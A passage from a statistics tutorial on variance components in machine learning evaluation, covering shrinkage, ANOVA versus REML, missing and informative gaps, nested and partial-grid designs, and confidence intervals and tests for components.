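A fitted model also provides a prediction for each random effect. Riezler and Hagmann give the general formula:

b̂ = ψZᵀV⁻¹(Y − Xβ̂)

In a balanced table, this amounts to multiplying each observed effect by a number between 0 and 1. For a setting, the number is

n_r / (n_r + σ²_res/σ²_r)

where n_r is the number of scores under that setting. Setting A averaged 6 points above the grand mean over four sentences. The factor is 4/(4 + 7/34.25) = 0.951, so the model predicts an effect of 5.7 points. Statisticians call this pull toward zero *shrinkage*.

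Shrinkage is needed because some of the 6 points of the setting with the highest average probably come from residuals that happened to be positive. Here the residuals are small, so the correction is small too. If the residual variance were 137 instead of 7, the factor would be one half and the predicted effect only 3 points. With residuals that large, shrinkage would be useful to a developer choosing the best of thirty learning rates from a few scores each, because the highest of thirty noisy averages usually overstates how good that setting is.

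An analyst should take the variance component from the fitted model, which gives 34.25, and not compute it from the predicted effects. The predicted effects have a variance of only 32.6, because shrinkage brings them closer together. The three observed setting means have a variance of 36, which includes some of the residual variance.

### When ANOVA and REML agree

In the example, REML gives exactly the same components as the ANOVA. This happens in any balanced design of the kind described so far, provided that none of the ANOVA estimates is negative. For such a table, the REML criterion, leaving out constants, is a sum with one part for each row of the ANOVA table:

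(3 log λ_s + 2550/λ_s) + (2 log λ_r + 288/λ_r) + (6 log σ²_res + 42/σ²_res)

The numbers 3, 2 and 6 are the degrees of freedom, and 2550, 288 and 42 are the sums of squares. Here λ_s = 3σ²_s + σ²_res and λ_r = 4σ²_r + σ²_res are expected mean squares. Each part of the criterion is smallest when the expected mean square equals the observed one. Minimizing the criterion therefore gives the ANOVA equations λ_s = 850, λ_r = 144 and σ²_res = 7.

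Boustanifar and Mansouri rely on this equality in their study of earnings calls, where they specify a model estimated by REML but compute the components from mean squares. They don't mention that the equality requires nonnegative estimates, but this condition probably holds. The component for calls is clearly positive even for the measure on which the models agreed least, where it makes up 4% of the variance. Each language model's average covers about 1,900 calls, so the component for models could only be negative if the averages were nearly identical.

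For the equality to be exact, the table must also be complete, but 98 of the 177,086 requested scores were unreadable. On any given measure, at least 1,878 of the 1,946 calls have valid scores from all seven models, and the equality would be exact on those calls.

ANOVA and REML give different estimates when an ANOVA estimate is negative. In the earlier variation on the example, where the ANOVA gave −0.5 for settings, a REML fit with lme4 gives zero. It then pools the differences between settings with the residual, as Thompson proposed, so the residual variance falls from 7 to (42 + 10)/(6 + 2) = 6.5. The item component rises from 281 to 281.2.

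A fit with an estimate on this boundary is called a *singular fit*, and lme4 prints a message about it. Analysts shouldn't ignore this message, because the estimates may not reveal a problem on their own. In the earlier example with one misrecorded score, the two large negative estimates from the ANOVA are an obvious warning sign, but REML returns 0, 0 and a residual variance of 459, which look like ordinary results.

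### Covariates and random slopes

In a balanced table without negative estimates, a mixed model doesn't improve on the ANOVA estimates of the variance components. It is more useful when the questions or the data are more complicated. For example, it can handle missing cells without a new set of equations.

The model can also include properties of the items. Hagmann and colleagues suggest fixed effects for the hyperparameter and for a property such as a sentence's readability, plus an interaction between them. In lme4, a model for learning rate and sentence length would be `score ~ rate * length + (1 | item)`. The interaction shows whether a high learning rate lowers scores more on long sentences than on short ones. The item component is now the variance among sentences that remains after accounting for length. If it drops sharply when length is added to the model, length explains much of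 why some sentences are harder than others.

Riezler and Hagmann used such a model to compare three versions of a translation program: a baseline, a version further trained on translations in which people had marked the errors, and a version further trained on translations that people had corrected. The scores measured how much editing the output still needed. When they included sentence length in the model, they found that most of the improvement came from sentences of more than 55 words, where both trained versions beat the baseline and corrections worked better than markings (p = 0.025). For sentences of 15 to 55 words, the version trained on corrections wasn't significantly better than the baseline (p = 0.21). A developer whose users mostly translate sentences of ordinary length would therefore have little reason to pay for corrections, though the average over all sentences might suggest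 otherwise.

A *random slope* lets the effect of a numerical variable differ from one item to the next. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with 18 people who slept only three hours a night and had their reaction times measured each day. The formula is `Reaction ~ Days + (Days | Subject)`. Reaction times started at about 251 milliseconds and rose by an average of 10.5 milliseconds a day, but this slope had a standard deviation of 5.9 between people, so some people's reactions slowed much more per day than others'.

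Random slopes can vary by sentence instead of by person. In the example, the four items lose an average of 7.5, 6, 6 and 4.5 points per step from setting A to setting C, and a random slope would estimate the variance of these losses across items. It describes only interactions in which each item's score changes by the same amount at every step, so it can't represent item 2, whose whole loss comes at the second step.

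By default, lme4 also estimates the correlation between slopes and starting values. Analysts often simplify the model by writing `(Days || Subject)`, which removes this correlation, but Bates and colleagues warn that the results then depend on where the variable's zero is. Zero is a natural starting point for days without sleep, but for the logarithm of a learning rate it corresponds to a learning rate of 1, which nobody would use. Removing the correlation in that case would impose an arbitrary assumption.

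### Normality and convergence

The mixed model assumes that random effects and residuals follow normal distributions. In a balanced table with no negative estimates, the estimated components equal the ANOVA estimates, so they don't depend on this assumption, but their standard errors do. *Estimation and Inference for Very Large Linear Mixed Effects Models* (Gao and Owen, 2016) warns that the usual likelihood-based standard errors of variance components can be wrong even in very large samples if the data aren't normal.

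Predicted effects also depend on the normality assumption. If a benchmark has only very easy and very hard questions, shrinkage pulls the predictions for both groups toward a middle difficulty that no question has. When each answer is scored right or wrong, the residuals can't be normal, so analysts often use a logistic mixed model instead.

Complicated models can also be hard to fit. A random-effects term with an intercept and one slope has three variances and covariances to estimate, and one with an intercept and four slopes has fifteen. A small evaluation doesn't have enough data to estimate so many, and the result is often a singular fit or a warning that the search hasn't converged. Sometimes the cause is only that the predictors have very different scales, such as a learning rate of 0.00001 and a text length of 10,000 characters, and rescaling them may be enough. Otherwise, the analyst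 can run a different search algorithm on the same model. If the estimates match, the warning was probably harmless. If they differ, the model is likely too complicated for the data, and the analyst should remove some terms.

### Large crossed data

Computing time depends on the shape of the data as well as the number of scores. An evaluation with many items and few settings takes relatively little time, because the software can eliminate the item effects one after another. For the 27 versions of the liver network, this would leave only a small system of equations for the versions. lme4 puts the factor with the most levels first to make use of this.

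The difficult case is two crossed factors that both have many levels. In online shops, for example, huge numbers of customers each rate a few of many products, and users' ratings of chatbot answers could take the same form. Pandolfi, Papaspiliopoulos and Zanella (2024), in *Conjugate gradient methods for high-dimensional GLMMs*, explain why sparse matrices stop helping here. Eliminating one customer's effect links all the products that the customer rated. After many such steps, nearly every product is linked to every other, and few zeros remain in the matrix. The computing time then grows with the cube of the number of effects.

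Gao and Owen express this in terms of the number of scores, N. A table with at most one score per cell has at least N cells, so one of its two factors has at least √N levels. Solving a general system of equations of that size takes time proportional to at least N^(3/2), so a hundred times as much data takes at least a thousand times as long. In simulations where the two factors had equal numbers of levels, the running time of a fast mixed-model program grew at close to this rate above about 10,000 scores. With five fixed effects, the program handled 6.5 million scores but ran out of memory at the next larger size they tried.

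*Efficient moment calculations for variance components in large unbalanced crossed random effects models* (Gao and Owen, 2016) instead estimates the components by the *method of moments*, which is close to classical ANOVA and sets observed sums of squared differences equal to their expected values. Its computing time grows only in proportion to N. The other paper extends the method to models with fixed effects. The method doesn't require normal distributions and is easy to run in parallel, but like ANOVA it can produce negative variance estimates.

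The simpler method lost only a modest amount of accuracy in their simulations, which used normal data and therefore favored maximum likelihood. Both methods were about equally accurate for the components of the two crossed factors, so someone who mainly wants to know how much variance comes from each factor loses very little accuracy by using the simpler one. Maximum likelihood estimated the residual variance more accurately, and its mean squared error for the fixed effects was about half as large.

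Gao and Owen also applied it to five million ratings of 6,318 items by 762,752 clients of the clothing company Stitch Fix. The variance components were 1.13 for clients, 0.15 for items and 4.47 for the residual. An ordinary regression, which treats all the ratings as independent, gave standard errors that were often too small by a factor of ten. For those estimates, the five million ratings carried no more information than about 50,000 independent ones. Ignoring the crossed structure of a large evaluation can thus be a much worse mistake than using a slightly less accurate estimator.

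More recent methods make the likelihood approach itself faster. Pandolfi and colleagues solve the equations approximately with *conjugate gradients*, which improves a trial solution step by step and needs only multiplications with the original sparse matrix. For typical crossed designs, the number of steps doesn't grow with the data, so the total time is again proportional to the size of the problem. Conjugate gradients works less well with nested factors, but the standard method handles those efficiently.

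Kündig and Sigrist (2025), in *Scalable Krylov Subspace Methods for Generalized Mixed-Effects Models with Crossed Random Effects*, add a fast method that uses random vectors to approximate the determinant in the likelihood. They fitted a model with two crossed random effects to the 32 million film ratings in MovieLens in less than four minutes, compared with more than 38 hours in lme4. Several other packages ran out of memory. Across their experiments, the approximate and exact methods gave essentially the same estimates.

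Bayesian analysis, which Gelman prefers when a component may be near zero, has a similar problem with large crossed data. A common algorithm for it, the *Gibbs sampler*, draws random values for one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. In the example, it would draw the grand mean, then the item effects, then the setting effects, and repeat. Given the twelve scores and fixed item and setting effects, each draw of the grand mean has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. But the full uncertainty about the grand mean, which includes the choice of sentences and learning rates, is about 9 points. The sampler therefore has to cover a wide range in small steps, and it becomes even slower on large data sets.

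*Scalable inference for crossed random effects models* (Papaspiliopoulos, Roberts and Zanella, 2018) removes this obstacle by drawing the grand mean together with each group of effects, so that the mean can rise and the item effects fall to match in one step. The paper proves that this *collapsed* sampler's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the data when every level of a factor has the same number of observations. The proof doesn't cover data with 90% of the cells missing at random, but simulations of that case closely matched the predicted speed. On a set of student evaluations with five factors, where the variances were also unknown, the collapsed sampler clearly outperformed the other leading algorithms tested.

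## Unbalanced, partial and missing data

Suppose the evaluation script crashed before scoring item 4 under setting A, so the 45 is missing from the example table. The average for setting A rises from 66 to 73 because item 4 is the hardest of the four. The averages for B and C still include item 4, so A appears to lead B by 13 points instead of 6.

The other eleven scores are enough to correct most of this error. Items 1, 2 and 3 scored 12, 6 and 10.5 points higher under A than their averages under B and C, a mean advantage of 9.5 points. Item 4 averaged 37.5 under B and C, so it would probably have scored about 47 under A. A least-squares fit with item and setting effects but no interaction gives exactly 47. Using that value for the missing score, setting A averages 66.5.

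### Why the ANOVA estimates stop being unique

The variance components are harder to correct than the averages. In the complete table, each factor had one sum of squares, but now each has two, depending on which factor the analyst enters first. If the learning-rate settings come first, their sum of squares is 630.5, computed from the raw averages of 73, 60 and 54. If the sentences come first, the sum of squares for settings is 252.5, because it measures only the variation that settings explain beyond the differences between sentences. Statisticians call the larger figure *unadjusted* and the smaller one *adjusted*. The unadjusted figure is so large because setting A now has easier sentences than B and C.

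Each sum of squares has its own expected value:

| Sum of squares | Value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, unadjusted | 630.5 | 7.27σ²_r + 0.18σ²_s + 2σ²_res |
| Settings, adjusted for items | 252.5 | 7σ²_r + 2σ²_res |
| Items, unadjusted | 2342.0 | 8.18σ²_s + 0.27σ²_r + 3σ²_res |
| Items, adjusted for settings | 1964.0 | 8σ²_s + 3σ²_res |
| Residual | 40.0 | 5σ²_res |

There are five equations for three unknown variances, and no three values satisfy them all. The residual component is 40/5 = 8. The adjusted sum of squares for settings gives a setting component of (252.5 − 16)/7 = 33.8. The adjusted sum of squares for items gives an item component of (1964 − 24)/8 = 242.5, but the unadjusted one gives 282.2. Both item estimates are unbiased.

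The choice matters even more for the settings, where the unadjusted sum of squares gives a component of 78.4 and the adjusted one gives 33.8. The equation for the unadjusted sum of squares includes the term 0.18σ²_s to correct for differences between sentences, but this correction is right only on average over all the sentences that might have been missing a score. Here it is too small because the hardest sentence is missing one. If item 2's score of 69 had been missing instead, the same correction would have been too large, and the unadjusted estimate would have been 19 and the adjusted estimate 37.

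For balanced data, the ANOVA estimators have minimum variance. *An overview of variance component estimation* notes that for unbalanced data they have no optimal property except unbiasedness. There is no general rule for choosing among them, because the best choice depends on the unknown variance components. For example, the unadjusted sum of squares for items is slightly more precise if learning rates hardly affect scores, but adjusting for learning rates is much safer if they have a large effect.

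### Henderson's methods, MINQUE and REML

Animal breeders faced this problem early. A bull's daughters live in many herds, but no herd has daughters of every bull, so a table of milk yields by bull and herd is mostly empty. In a 1953 paper, Charles Henderson, an animal scientist at Cornell University, described three ways to extend the ANOVA method to such data. According to the American Society of Animal Science, the paper became one of the most cited in the scientific literature.

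Henderson's Method I uses only unadjusted sums of squares, which are easy to compute by hand. For the eleven scores, it subtracts 2342 and 630.5 from a total of 2634.5, which leaves −338 for the residual. A true sum of squares cannot be negative; this one is because the variation that items and settings share has been subtracted twice. Solving the equations gives a residual variance of −51.5. Method II adapts the calculation to models with fixed effects by first removing estimates of those effects from the data. Method III fits successively larger models and uses the adjusted sums of squares, but the analyst still has to choose the order of the terms.

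In the early 1970s the statistician C. R. Rao proposed a more general criterion, *minimum norm quadratic unbiased estimation* (MINQUE). Rao started with the estimate we would use if we could observe the random effects directly. The MINQUE estimate is the closest to it among all unbiased estimates that are quadratic functions of the scores and don't change when the fixed effects shift. The result depends on the relative sizes of the components that the analyst assumes before seeing the data. A common version called MIVQUE(0) assumes that only the residual varies.

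REML removes this dependence on a starting assumption. If the analyst uses the MINQUE estimates as the new assumption and repeats this until the estimates stop changing, the result is the REML estimate, as long as no component is negative. The program described in TIBCO's *Estimation of Variance Components* starts its REML search from the MIVQUE(0) estimates.

For the example, the methods give these components:

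| Method | Items | Settings | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete table, any method | 281 | 34.25 | 7 |
| Both factors adjusted | 242.5 | 33.8 | 8 |
| Method III, items first | 282.2 | 33.8 | 8 |
| Method III, settings first | 242.5 | 78.4 | 8 |
| Method I | 302.0 | 93.3 | −51.5 |
| MIVQUE(0) | 256.8 | 73.5 | −0.1 |
| REML | 273.5 | 37.0 | 8.0 |

When a score is missing, REML leaves its row out of Y, X and Z and uses every remaining score, with weights that depend on the estimated variances. Under the REML estimates, noise and interaction make two scores for the same sentence differ by about 4 points, while two scores for different sentences typically differ by about 24. REML therefore compares learning rates almost entirely within sentences, so the misleading average of 73 has little influence. If the sentences had all been about equally hard, REML would have given the raw averages more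 weight. The fitted model predicts a value of 46.7 for the missing score.

One table can't prove that REML is better, and Method III with items first happens to come closer to the original values. But REML doesn't require the analyst to choose an order, so its estimates can't depend on that choice.

### What remains to be said for ANOVA

ANOVA estimates are unbiased even if the effects are not normally distributed, provided that the pattern of missing scores is unrelated to the scores themselves. ANOVA also extends to cells with unequal numbers of scores, as the table of expected values shows. Gao and Owen's method of moments is one such extension. It also gives somewhat conservative estimates of each component's uncertainty and predicts the missing scores.

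*Ask Which, Not How Good* uses ANOVA because the analysis required estimating the components many times, for different panels of judges and sets of questions, and another 600 to 800 times for each confidence interval. ANOVA's equations give each estimate immediately, whereas REML requires a search. The paper recommends REML for a single definitive analysis.

However, the paper analyzes only a *complete block*, a part of the table without gaps, to keep the equations simple. This can discard a lot of data, because a single missing score can remove a whole question or system. In one experiment, four judges compared 12 systems with a baseline on 24 questions, once with the system's answer first and once with the baseline's first. The complete block for both orders together has only 11 systems and 19 questions, so the analysis discards 27% of the planned combinations. In the example table, the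 easiest way to get a complete block is to drop item 4, but this lowers the item component from 281 to 155.5 because item 4 is the hardest sentence.

### When a mixed model can ignore the gaps

Hagmann and colleagues list "the elegant handling of missing data situations" among the advantages of mixed models. REML can produce estimates from data with almost any pattern of gaps, but they are trustworthy only if the gaps are *ignorable*, meaning that whether a score is missing does not depend on its value once the observed scores and the known items and settings are taken into account.

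Gaps from network failures usually meet this condition, since a dropped connection is unrelated to the quality of an answer. A few such gaps also do little damage. In the artificial data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no variance component by more than 0.001.

Gaps can also be ignorable without being random. Suppose a developer tries thirty learning rates on the first 50 sentences and continues with only the ten best. The missing scores belong mostly to bad learning rates, but the developer's decision depended entirely on scores that are still in the data. A likelihood method can account for this selection if the model is right and the analyst keeps the early scores of the twenty rejected learning rates. ANOVA estimates would generally be biased, because their expected values are derived assuming that the scores did not affect which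 ones are missing.

The third possibility is the dangerous one. Suppose the evaluation script fails on any translation that would have scored below 50 and returns no score. In the example, this removes all three scores for item 4. The other nine form a balanced table with an average of 66.7, and REML gives components of 155.5 for items, 39.5 for settings and 8.5 for the residual. Only the log of failed cases would show that a hard sentence is missing.

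A mixed model also needs enough overlap between levels to tell the factors apart. Suppose the developer scores sentences 1 and 2 only under learning-rate settings A and B, and sentences 3 and 4 only under C. The first group averages 76.25 and the second 43. The complete table shows that only about 9 points of this difference come from the learning rate and most of the rest from the sentences, but the two effects can't be separated using the six remaining scores alone. The software would still print estimates, because the model assumes that neither group of sentences is systematically harder. The same problem arises when a laboratory tests its old models on an old version of a benchmark and its new models on a new version. A few questions shared by both versions would provide the necessary overlap.

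Some programs print a matrix that helps detect such problems. In an example with wheat data, a nonzero entry for variety and plot is, according to TIBCO's manual, a sign that these two factors partly overlap. The same matrix has identical rows for plots and for error, so the data can determine only the sum of those two variances, whichever estimator is used.

### Failed runs, refusals and cut-off answers

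Many missing scores in machine learning are informative. Suppose the developer in the example also tries a fourth learning rate, which is so high that training *diverges*, meaning that the adjustments grow out of control and the resulting model produces nonsense. If the developer leaves this run out, settings still account for 10.6% of the variance. If the developer instead gives all four sentences a score of 0 under the new setting, the setting component rises from 34 to 905 and settings account for 81%.

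The appropriate figure depends on the population of settings the developer has in mind. The failure should be included if the developer wants to know how risky it is to pick a learning rate without much experience. A developer who would notice the failure and restart should exclude it, but then the result applies only to learning rates that work. A single variance is a poor summary of a mixture of ordinary scores and zeros, so reporting the share of failed runs separately is usually clearer.

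Excluding refusals can also bias a comparison between models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* studies four models' responses to 36 prompts from a safety benchmark and drops three of the 144 responses because the model refused. Dropping three responses can hardly change the result, but if a cautious model refused a third of the prompts, the same rule would remove many of its safest responses and make it look more like the others.

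The paper's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shows how much one such decision can matter. It uses four wordings of the prompt, with average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. The terms that involve the prompt together account for 2.7% of the variance of the estimated average. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which made many responses so long that they were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share of the variance to 70%.

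The paper requires all versions of a prompt to ask for the same answer format, so it excludes the fifth wording. This is reasonable for measuring how much harmless rewording matters. The 70% mostly measures a conflict between one prompt and the length limit, and some of the cut-off responses might have reached the right answer. But a user who forgot the instruction would still face that conflict. Leaving out only the cut-off responses would not be a safe compromise, since models may well write longer answers to harder questions. The paper publishes both figures and explains why they differ, which is more informative than either figure alone.

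Truncated answers can also inflate the variance component for systems, which analysts usually count as signal. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, about 15% of the answers reached the length limit. The judges all saw the same truncated answers and marked them down, so wordy systems consistently got lower scores. An analysis of variance attributes this difference to the systems, though part of it comes from the experimenter's choice of limit.

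The judges in that study also had a length limit. Some were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a limit long enough for a score can be too short for the reasoning. These judges returned empty responses without any error message. When the author repeated the experiment with longer instructions, one judge failed so often that the analysis lost that judge and 12 of the 50 questions. Because the two experiments then had different questions, systems and judges, the author analyzed both again using only the 38 systems, 33 questions and 8 judges they had in common. The systems' share of the variance changed from 4.5% to 4.8% in one experiment and from 9.1% to 8.4% in the other, so the missing data had not caused the difference in this share between the experiments.

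### Replicates that are only copies

Data can also be missing from a table that has no empty cells. The judges in the same study were supposed to score each answer three times, but the service handling the requests stored each response and returned it again when the request was repeated. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were exact copies and the estimated noise was zero, which could have been mistaken for perfect consistency in the judges. The copies were detected because the log recorded an identifier for each response, and a copy had the same identifier as the original.

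Copied scores also distort the interaction component. In the replicated version of the example, the components were 6 for interaction and 2 for noise. If the second score in each cell had been a copy of the first, the noise component would have been 0 and the interaction 7. The developer would have concluded that the whole residual came from real differences in how sentences respond to the learning rate, and that repeated runs were a waste of money.

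A noise component of exactly zero is a good reason to check the log before interpreting the result. The repeated scores may be copies, but a deterministic system also gives the same score every time.

### Nested designs

Some tables are incomplete by design. Suppose the developer tries three new learning rates for every sentence, twelve in all, and gets the same twelve scores as before. Learning rates are now nested within sentences, so the ANOVA table has only two rows. The mean square for items is still 850. The mean square within items is (288 + 42)/8 = 41.25, which estimates the sum of the setting and residual components (34.25 + 7). The developer can no longer estimate the two components separately.

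A mixed model can treat this nested design as a crossed one with most of its cells missing, as Riezler and Hagmann note, but it can't recover information that the design doesn't provide.

A small crossed part can supply that information at little cost. In the translation project behind Riezler and Hagmann's experiment with ten raters, each document went to a different person to save money, so differences between raters could not be separated from differences between documents. Five sentences annotated by all ten raters were added to this nested design, which made it possible to estimate how much the raters differed.

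Nesting also matters when the systems under comparison are variants of one another. The 42 systems in *Ask Which, Not How Good* are 14 language models with three prompt configurations each. The paper treats configurations as nested within models and splits the variance between systems into variance between models and variance between configurations of the same model. Configurations account for 55.7% of the variance between systems on the questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, and for 46.7% and 26.1% on two similar benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A reader who attributed all the variance between systems on MT-Bench to differences between models would therefore overestimate how well the benchmark distinguishes models.

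### Partial grids

Tuning a model usually produces another kind of incomplete table. Five hyperparameters with three values each give 243 combinations, and few developers train them all. The trained combinations form a *partial grid*. But each trained model normally runs on the whole test set, so items are still crossed with every trained configuration.

Riezler and Hagmann use this fact to simplify the model. They prove that items are uncorrelated with all other factors in such a design, because every item has scores from the same configurations. The analyst can therefore fit only an item effect and a residual, and the item component should stay the same however the analyst later divides the residual among hyperparameters.

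Only the mean square for items stays exactly the same. In the example, the short model gives an item component of (850 − 41.25)/3 = 269.6, compared with 281 when the model includes the learning rate. The short model subtracts too much because it treats the learning rates as if each sentence had its own. The discrepancy is the setting component divided by the number of settings, here 34.25/3 = 11.4. With dozens of settings and small hyperparameter effects, the discrepancy is negligible.

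The shortcut doesn't help separate the effects of the hyperparameters. If a developer tried high dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) only with low learning rates, the partial grid can't reliably separate the effects of the two, although the items' share of the variance would still be usable.

Riezler and Hagmann tested the method on the translation program trained on marked errors. The program had learned first from about 6 million sentence pairs and then from 1,042 marked sentences. The items were just over 1,040 test sentences, again scored by how much editing their translations needed. The original project had trained 27 versions with different learning rates, random seeds and three kinds of dropout. Riezler and Hagmann added a full grid of 162 versions, then an extended grid of 768 that included versions without dropout and with learning rates that were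 probably too high.

| Grid | Sentence component | Learning rate | Residual | Sentences' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, 27 versions | 0.0905 | 0.0008 | 0.0189 | 81.9% |
| Full, 162 versions | 0.109 | 0.0004 | 0.0173 | 85.9% |
| Extended, 768 versions | 0.0902 | 0.0024 | 0.0246 | 76.8% |

For the 27 versions, the short model gave the same sentence component, 0.0905, and a share of 82.1%, so the shortcut worked. But the sentence component differs between grids, even though the sentences are the same. The proof covers different ways of dividing the variance in one set of scores, so it doesn't apply when the developer adds new models, which may do poorly on different sentences.

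Riezler and Hagmann conjecture that a partial grid chosen by hand gives items a lower share than the full grid would. They suggest that people who tune models by hand look for settings that make a difference and skip the ones in between. The partial grid would then contain more variation from hyperparameters than the full one. The rise from 81.9% to 85.9% is consistent with this.

This support is weak, however. If only the hyperparameter and residual components had changed, the sentences' share would have risen to about 83.5%, so more than half of the increase came from the larger sentence component, which the conjecture doesn't explain. The support also comes from a single comparison, for one model and one team's choice of 27 versions. A better test would draw many random sets of 27 versions from the full grid and check whether the hand-picked set has unusually high hyperparameter variance.

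In the example table, whether the conjecture holds depends on which settings are missing. With all three learning rates, sentences account for 87.2% of the variance. If the developer tries only the extremes, A and C, the share falls to 78.7%, so the partial grid gives a conservative estimate, as Riezler and Hagmann expect. But if the developer abandons C because it performs badly, the share rises to 92.5%, and the model looks less sensitive to the learning rate than it is. Automatic tuning programs often do the same, concentrating on promising settings to save computing time.

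Riezler and Hagmann call their conjecture a rule of thumb and warn that it comes with no guarantee. One reason can be seen in the extended grid, where adding extreme values made the learning-rate component almost six times as large as in the full grid and lowered the sentences' share to 76.8%, below the partial grid's 81.9%. The partial grid's estimate was therefore conservative compared with the original full grid but optimistic compared with the extended one.

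## How precise the components are, and which factors should be random

The setting component of 34.25 is estimated from only three averages (66, 60 and 54), one for each learning rate. If the developer drew the three rates from a normally distributed population, the sum of squares for settings divided by its expected mean square follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The middle 95% of that distribution lies between 0.051 and 7.38. Dividing 288 by these limits gives an expected mean square between 39 and 5,688. If we treat the residual mean square of 7 as exact, subtracting it and dividing by 4 puts the setting component between about 8 and 1,420. The typical shift in average score from a new learning rate could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 38 points.

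More sentences would hardly help. With a thousand of them, the residuals would nearly cancel out of the three averages, but an estimate of 34.25 would still have an interval from 9 to 1,350, because the developer would still have tried only three learning rates. The interval narrows only as the number of levels grows:

| Learning rates tried | 95% interval around an estimate of 34.25 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 9 to 1,350 |
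| 10 | 16 to 114 |
| 30 | 22 to 62 |
| 100 | 26 to 46 |

Most test sets have enough items to estimate the item component fairly precisely. The components for prompts, judges and hyperparameter values are less precise because studies usually include only a few of each. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, for example, the component estimated from three judging models had an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The tutorial recommends writing six to ten prompts, since paraphrases are easy to write. The interval's upper limit is about 14 times the estimate with four prompts and 3.3 times with ten. Suitable models are harder to find, so the tutorial suggests reporting the interval, using a Bayesian analysis, or making no claims about models outside the study.

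### Five intervals for the same component

The chi-square calculation suits a balanced table with a small residual. Software uses more general methods, and for the three learning rates they disagree widely:

| Method | 95% interval for the setting component |
|---|---|
| Wald | −36 to 105 |
| Satterthwaite | 9 to 1,890 |
| Profile likelihood (REML) | 6 to 630 |
| Parametric bootstrap | 0 to 131 |
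| Bayesian, uniform prior on the standard deviation | 12 to 71,500 |

The *Wald* interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is symmetric, but the uncertainty about a variance is heavily skewed, so the interval here includes impossible negative values and its upper limit is far too low.

*Satterthwaite's* method approximates the distribution of the estimate by a single chi-square distribution with the same mean and variance. This works well when one mean square is much larger than the other, as it is here (144 against 7), but fails when they are similar. If the mean square for settings had been 10, the approximation would have had 0.15 degrees of freedom and the upper limit would have been about 5 × 10¹⁹. The method gives no interval when the estimate is negative.

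For a *profile likelihood* interval, the software tries many values of the setting component, refits the other parameters each time, and keeps the values that fit nearly as well as the best one. The interval can be lopsided, which is appropriate here. With three levels and a negligible residual, it would contain the true value about 93% of the time, close to the nominal 95%. The method becomes unreliable when a component is near zero.

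In a *parametric bootstrap*, the analyst simulates new tables from the fitted model, estimates the component in each, and takes the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval. Every simulation uses 34.25 as the true component, so the interval can leave out much larger values that could also have produced the data. For example, a true component of 300 would give an estimate of 34.25 or less about 11% of the time, but the bootstrap interval excludes it. With three levels, such intervals miss the true value about a quarter of the time.

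A Bayesian interval also depends on a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value was before seeing the data. Gelman uses a uniform prior for the standard deviation. For the learning rates, this allows a standard deviation of up to 267 points on a scale that ends at 100. With only two levels, the posterior has infinite mass at large values, so no interval exists. A prior that rules out impossible values solves the problem, but the prior then mostly determines the upper limit.

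### Components near zero

Confidence intervals for a small variance component can be unreliable even when the factor has many levels. Zhang, Ekvall and Molstad (2024), in *Fast and reliable confidence intervals for a variance component*, found that when the true value is close to zero, Wald and likelihood-ratio intervals can contain it much more or much less often than they should. A larger sample narrows the range of values where this happens, but at any sample size some positive values are small enough for the estimate to behave as if the component were zero.

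Their alternative uses the *score*, the slope of the log-likelihood at a candidate value. At the true value, this slope should differ from zero only by chance, so the interval includes every candidate whose slope is small relative to its expected variability. This reasoning holds even when the true value is zero.

Shedden and Ekvall (2026), in *Score-based confidence intervals for variance-covariance parameters in linear mixed models*, extend the method to models with several components by letting the other variances go negative while they test the one of interest. In simulations with 800 observations and several components near zero, nominal 95% likelihood-ratio intervals contained the true value 93% of the time in a model with three variances, but only 65% of the time in a model with seven. They had searched for designs that would make these intervals fail, so this is close to a worst case.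 Coverage of their own intervals stayed near 95% throughout.

They also tried lme4's profile intervals on data about the social skills of 158 autistic children. Three of the four intervals had an endpoint at zero or infinity because the calculation had failed. lme4 also profiles the ordinary likelihood even after a REML fit.

Shedden and Ekvall's guarantee holds only as the data become increasingly informative about every component. Their simulations of grouped data used at least 20 groups, so they give little reason to expect similar results with only three learning rates.

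### Testing whether a component is zero

An analyst who only wants to know whether a factor matters can use a likelihood-ratio test, which doubles the difference in log-likelihood between the models fitted with and without the component. In large samples, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom if the true parameter could lie on either side of the tested value. A variance component doesn't meet this condition, because the tested value is zero and a variance can't be negative.

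If the component really is zero, about half of all samples would fit best with a negative variance. The software sets the estimate to zero in those samples, so both models fit equally well and the likelihood-ratio statistic is exactly 0. In the other half, the statistic follows its usual distribution. The result is an equal mixture of chi-square distributions with 0 and 1 degrees of freedom, whose 5% critical value is 2.71 instead of 3.84. An analyst who uses 3.84 will reject a true null hypothesis only 2.5% of the time and will miss some real effects that the correct value would detect.

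For the learning rates, the restricted likelihood ratio statistic is 8.14. Its p-value is 0.0043 with the ordinary distribution and 0.0022 with the mixture. The F test, which is exact for this balanced table, gives a p-value of 0.0021.

The equal mixture isn't always so accurate. Brazzale and Mameli (2022), in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, explain that Stram and Lee derived it in 1994 for data with many independent groups. A crossed table has no such groups, because every score shares its sentence with some scores and its learning rate with others. If learning rates had no effect, the statistic would be 0 in 58% of tables with four sentences and three rates, and in 63% with very many sentences. In 2004 Crainiceanu and Ruppert found the exact distribution without assuming independent groups. Analysts can simulate it quickly, because the computing time depends on the number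 of random effects, not the number of scores. However, *Likelihood ratio test for variance components in nonlinear mixed effects models* (2017) describes their result as limited to models with a single random effect.

Testing several components at once produces more complicated mixtures of chi-squared distributions. In the simplest case, two components with independent estimates, the weights are ¼, ½ and ¼ for 0, 1 and 2 degrees of freedom. In general, the weights depend on how the estimates are related. The R package *varTestnlme* (2020) implements these tests.

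A component can have a small p-value and still be estimated imprecisely. The same three averages give a p-value of 0.002 and an interval from 8 to 1,420. In his *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"* (2005), Gelman says that a nonzero population variance is inherently difficult to estimate even with five levels, and that classical analysis partly avoids this problem by testing for zero instead.
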